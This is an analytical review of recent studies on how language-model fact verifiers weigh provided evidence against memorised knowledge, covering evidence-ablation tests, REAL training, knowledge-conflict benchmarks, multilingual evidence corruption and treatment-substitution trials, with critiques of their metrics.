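Deng and colleagues' test, *Fact-Ablated Evaluation*, removes evidence instead of altering it. The model receives a claim and a set of sentences, and returns a verdict with the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should change its verdict to "not enough information". In one FEVER example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers removed the supporting sentence, a Llama 3 model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence.

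Their measure of the first reaction is *immediate sensitivity*:

IS = 1 − *a₁* / *a₀*

Here *a₀* is accuracy with all the sentences and *a₁* is accuracy after the first removal. Both are measured against the original verdict, so a good verifier should have a high *a₀* and an *a₁* close to zero. The table gives the results on FEVER, with IS as a percentage. The accuracies after removal are derived from the published scores.

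| Model | Accuracy at first | After one removal | After four removals | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.91 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.18% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL training | 95.66% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.06 |

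Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be legitimate, though, because a Wikipedia page often states a fact more than once and the test deletes only the sentences that the model cited. Gemini's accuracy fell from 20% after one removal to about 1% after four, so leftover evidence probably explains most of the verdicts it kept early on.

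That explanation works less well for Llama and GPT-4o-mini. After four rounds, Llama still gave the original verdict on about a quarter of claims, and GPT-4o-mini on about a fifth. But only 56% of the sentences Llama cited were in the annotated evidence, so the relevant sentences may have stayed in place.

The researchers also looked for signs of memory in Llama's internal state. As they removed evidence, this state moved towards the one produced by the claim alone. On the scientific dataset SciFact, a measure of alignment between the two states rose from 0.427 to 0.456. The change is small, and some of it is expected because an input with fewer evidence sentences is more like an input with none.

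### Training with and without evidence

REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) is the training method that Deng and colleagues propose. The model sees each claim *c* twice, once with the full set of sentences *S* and once without the annotated evidence *E*\*. If *l*\* is the correct verdict, the loss is

*L* = −log *P*(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(not enough information, no evidence | *c*, *S* without *E*\*)

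Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when the evidence is present, but gives "not enough information" a probability of only 0.1 when the evidence is missing. The cross-entropy loss is 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Standard fine-tuning uses only the first loss, which is so small that training barely changes the model.

This works only if removing the annotated evidence leaves nothing else that settles the claim. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence for a verdict, but not necessarily all of it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models search for further evidence and kept the sentences that most of them selected.

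The effect carried over to other subjects. After training only on FEVER, Llama's immediate sensitivity was between 92 and 96 on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. However, its accuracy on Climate-FEVER was 74.86%, compared with 84.45% after standard fine-tuning. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources, which a model trained to detect gaps may reject too readily.

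The comparison with standard fine-tuning is also flawed, because Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information" and so trained the model on only two verdicts. Its score of 10.75 may just mean that it learned never to give the third. To find out how much memory contributed, they could fine-tune another model with FEVER's ordinary "not enough information" claims included.

### Noticing a gap without reading the answer

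A model can have a high sensitivity score without recognizing whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. For example, a verifier could answer "not enough information" when no sentence is relevant to the claim, and otherwise ignore the content of the evidence and answer from memory. Its immediate sensitivity would be close to 100, and its accuracy on FEVER could be high. But like any model that answers from memory, it would never get both verdicts right in a contrastive pair.

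REAL doesn't penalise this strategy. FEVER's evidence comes from Wikipedia and usually agrees with what a model has memorised, so answering from memory satisfies the first term of the loss, and noticing the gap satisfies the second. Relying on the phrase "did not" would often work too. None of the four evaluation datasets consists of contrastive pairs, so the results can't rule out either shortcut.

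It would help to add a third version of each example, so that the model sees the claim with the original evidence, with the evidence removed, and with the evidence edited to reverse the verdict. The model would pass only if it answered with the original verdict, "not enough information" and the opposite verdict, in that order. Models could also be trained on all three versions, with an extra loss term for the edited evidence.

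### Correcting models and misleading them

Sun and colleagues study what happens when a model's memory conflicts with the evidence. In their test, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), they first ask a model repeatedly for a verdict on a claim without evidence. They then give it correct evidence if the verdict was wrong, or evidence altered to suggest the opposite verdict if it was right. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong verdicts that the model fixes, and the *persistence rate* is the share of right verdicts that stay right.

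The claims come from PolitiFact, Snopes and QuanTemp. These are examples of the two kinds of altered evidence:

- *Entity swap*: American strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen in March 2025 become strikes in Oman in March 2026.
- *Rewritten evidence*: for the true claim that tax loopholes reward companies for moving jobs abroad, the new text describes tax credits that encourage them to expand in the United States.

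The table combines the published results for claims on which a model's answers from memory were consistent and those on which they varied.

| Model | Right from memory | Persistence rate | Correction rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 70.2% | 43.5% | +0.235 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 55.0% | 52.2% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49.2% | 53.3% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 51.0% | 31.8% | −0.115 |
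| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 61.6% | 27.3% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 39.8% | 27.0% | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 30.7% | 33.7% | −0.661 |

The *margin* is the correction rate plus the persistence rate, minus 1. Sun and colleagues calculate it separately for consistent and varying answers and add the two results, so the total can range from −2 to 2. This gives a small group of claims as much weight as a large one. For example, about 95% of Qwen3-32B's answers were consistent, but the other 5% have equal weight in its total.

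A model that always followed the evidence would correct every error but keep none of its right answers, so its margin would be zero. A model that ignored the evidence completely or guessed would also score zero. A positive margin requires some ability to tell true evidence from false. In the same tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.50, while the 1-billion and 3-billion versions scored below zero, so larger models may be better at telling them apart.

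DeepSeek-V3 also corrected its errors less often when it was more confident. It corrected 67.0% of errors when its answers from memory had varied, but 40.8% when it had given the same wrong answer every time.

The low correction rates are partly due to the test's design, not just to models favoring memory over the evidence. The models had to choose between *supports* and *refutes*, even when the supposedly correct evidence didn't settle the claim. For example, the evidence for a claim that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts covers his signing of the law and its use as a blueprint for federal legislation, but not the state's finances. Something other than missing knowledge must also have affected Mistral-7B's answers from memory, since its accuracy was 14.7% and guessing between two verdicts would give about 50%.

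The altered evidence has similar problems. Evidence about strikes in Oman in 2026 doesn't refute a claim about strikes in Yemen in 2025, so a model may keep its verdict simply because the new text is irrelevant. Three people checked 100 altered texts and judged, by majority vote, that 90% of the entity swaps and 86% of the rewritten texts gave the intended misleading signal. Most models were much easier to mislead with rewritten evidence than with entity swaps. Sun and colleagues see rewritten evidence as a harder kind of conflict, but it may also contradict the claim more directly.

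A separate part of the test uses 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had judged wrongly without evidence. When given evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected about 97% of these errors and Phi-4 about 25%. But all the claims are true, so a model could get every one right by answering *supports* whenever it received evidence.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose between the two sources. They sample the model's probability that the claim is true several times, with and without evidence, and measure how much it varies:

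JSD = *H*(average probability) − average of *H*(each probability)

*H* is entropy, which is highest when the model is split evenly between the two verdicts. If the JSD with evidence exceeds the JSD without it by about 0.06 to 0.08, the method uses the answer from memory. Across six models, it gave 57% to 63% accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect evidence. Always following the evidence would give at most 50%. But Qwen3-32B scored 63% with this method, compared with 88% from memory in the main test. If the claims were similar, it would have done much better by ignoring the evidence.

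### Misleading edits in four languages

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, damaged evidence for 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence was a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah deleted random sentences, deleted the sentences most similar to the claim, replaced sentences with unrelated ones, or changed details in the most relevant sentences. Each kind of damage affected 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

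Misleading edits reduced accuracy the most. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English fell from 80.00% with the undamaged article to 22.11% at the lower level of editing and 16.84% at the higher one. In German it fell from 70.53% to 24.21%. In Greek and Romanian, accuracy was only 24.74% and 17.89% even with undamaged evidence. Translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.21% and 50.53%.

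Shah compares each answer with the original verdict, even after the evidence has changed, and describes the accuracy as covering only refuted claims. However, the scores seem to include the other claims too, perhaps with every "refuted" answer counted as right. In English, 181 of the 190 claims are refuted, but 80.00% gives a whole number of claims only if all 190 are counted. In German, 109 are refuted, but 70.53% corresponds to 134 out of 190.

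This scoring makes the fall to 16.84% hard to interpret. If an edit makes the article support the claim, a model that reads carefully should answer "supported", but Shah counts that answer as an error. Deleting the most relevant sentences lowered accuracy to 55.79% at the lower level. Some of the resulting errors may be "not enough evidence" answers, which Deng and colleagues would count as successes.

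Misleading edits to the evidence harmed the models' explanations less than their verdicts. DeepSeek R1, as a judge, gave Llama's English answers 19 points out of 25 with unedited evidence and 15.5 after the heavier misleading edits. Shah suggests that such judges underestimate the damage. But Shah had told the judges to assess how well the model used the evidence it received, so a model that drew the conclusion a false article supported would deserve a good score.

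### Two standards for a right answer

These tests disagree about what a verifier should do:

| Test | Change to the evidence | Answer that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER Symmetric and VitaminC | It now points the other way | The opposite verdict |
| Fact-Ablated Evaluation | The cited sentences are gone | Not enough information |
| PAVE, persistence rate | It now points the other way | The original verdict |
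| Shah's multilingual test | Sentences are missing, replaced or edited | The original verdict |

A model that always followed the evidence it was given would do very well on the first two tests and have a persistence rate near zero. So the same behaviour can count as careful reading in one paper and as gullibility in another.

One reason for a verifier to follow altered evidence is that FEVER's definition of a verdict excludes prior knowledge. Following the text also lets the verifier handle facts that have changed since its training, as when Simona Halep won her first Wimbledon title. People can then check the verdict too, because they can read the text but can't inspect a language model's memory.

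The argument against always following the evidence is that, in real use, a search may return errors or deliberate falsehoods. People use a fact-checker to find out whether a claim is true, so a system that repeats false evidence has failed them, even if it read the evidence correctly. But resisting evidence is useful only when the model's memory is right. Sun and colleagues accept this for recent events, where a model's memory is outdated or missing, so they test only whether the model uses evidence to correct its answer.

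Both arguments seem right, but one is about whether a text supports a claim and the other is about whether the claim is true. Test designers should state which of the two their test measures.

### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, provide a useful test of both views. They started with 203 questions about whether a treatment leads to higher, lower or similar outcomes than an alternative, along with reports of clinical trials that answer them. GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with one of four kinds of term:

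- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for another condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas

Nine models chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". The *evidence adherence rate* is the share of answers that match the experts' answer to the original question. Matching that answer means treating the new term as a valid treatment, so a high rate isn't necessarily good here.

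The models often answered "uncertain" about nonsensical treatments when they had no trial reports, but when given the reports, they gave much the same answers as for the original treatments. No model refused to answer for safety reasons. Up to 80% of responses about toxic substances gave no indication that anything was wrong. One response about a trial of a "ladder" simply laid out a plan to subtract the standard group's percentage from the ladder group's.

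Models should clearly follow the evidence when a word is invented. A model can't have memorised any results for "blirbex", and the name could belong to a new drug. But an answer about mustard gas that gives no warning is hard to defend. A doctor would presumably accept the unfamiliar name and question the poison, whereas the models treated the two cases much alike. If the rule were always to follow the evidence, both responses would count as correct. A model that relied only on memory would have no answer for the new drug.

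A model can adhere to the evidence without reading it well. In one group of results, adherence was between 40% and 60%, while always answering "no difference" would match the experts 46.3% of the time. The similarity in adherence across the four kinds of term is more informative than the rate itself.

A case study of one word in one model also gives some evidence of how context overrides a model's memory. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from treatments by their representations inside Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to the word "toaster" throughout a set of altered trial reports. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials.

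### What the instructions ask for

The prompt could determine whether a model should rely only on the evidence or also use its memory. For example, the claim might be that Peter Yates directed *Bullitt*, with the evidence altered to name Philip D'Antoni as director. If the prompt tells the model to judge only whether the text supports the claim, even if the text seems wrong, the right answer is *refutes*. If it tells the model to judge whether the claim is true, using the text and any other knowledge and allowing for errors in the text, the right answer is that the claim is true.

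The existing tests are less clear about which source a model should follow. Sun and colleagues tell models to use the provided information "and your internal knowledge", without saying which should prevail in a conflict, so both the persistence they measure and following the text are compatible with the prompt. Shah asks models to ground their reasoning in the evidence but penalises them when they do. Mo and colleagues begin many questions with "Given these studies", which a model could reasonably take as a request to summarise the trials at face value.

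For that reason, their sceptical prompt is a better test of whether a model can resist bad evidence. It tells the model to question how plausible the evidence is and to lean towards "uncertain" if it seems weak. Even then, the average increase in "uncertain" answers from the original to the substituted treatments was below 13 percentage points for every model. Two smaller models also tended to accept the evidence after another model had flagged it as implausible or dangerous. These failures are hard to attribute to instruction-following, because the prompts had asked for doubt.

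Models can also fail when a premise contradicts their memory. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) premises about cause and effect. Accuracy was at least 90% when a premise agreed with common knowledge, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when it contradicted common knowledge. In one example, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The model has to accept the premise and combine it with a fact about cacti from memory, which is harder than comparing a claim with a sentence of evidence.

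In fact verification, recent models seem better at following altered evidence. Qwen3-8B followed it in most of VitaminC's numerical pairs without special training. In the small test by Usmanova and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse with evidence from a keyword search than from memory alone, so it evidently didn't always fall back on its memory when the evidence was poor. Most of the models in the conflict studies are smaller or older than Claude Opus 4.8, so their failure rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

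A stricter test would ask a model two questions about every altered example, whether the text supports the claim and whether the claim is true, and count the example only if both answers are right. A model that always follows the text or always relies on memory would get one of them wrong. The examples would have to concern facts that the model gets right without evidence, since otherwise it has no basis for rejecting the altered version. A fact-checking system could answer both questions at once by giving a verdict based on the text and a separate warning if the text conflicts with what the model has learned.
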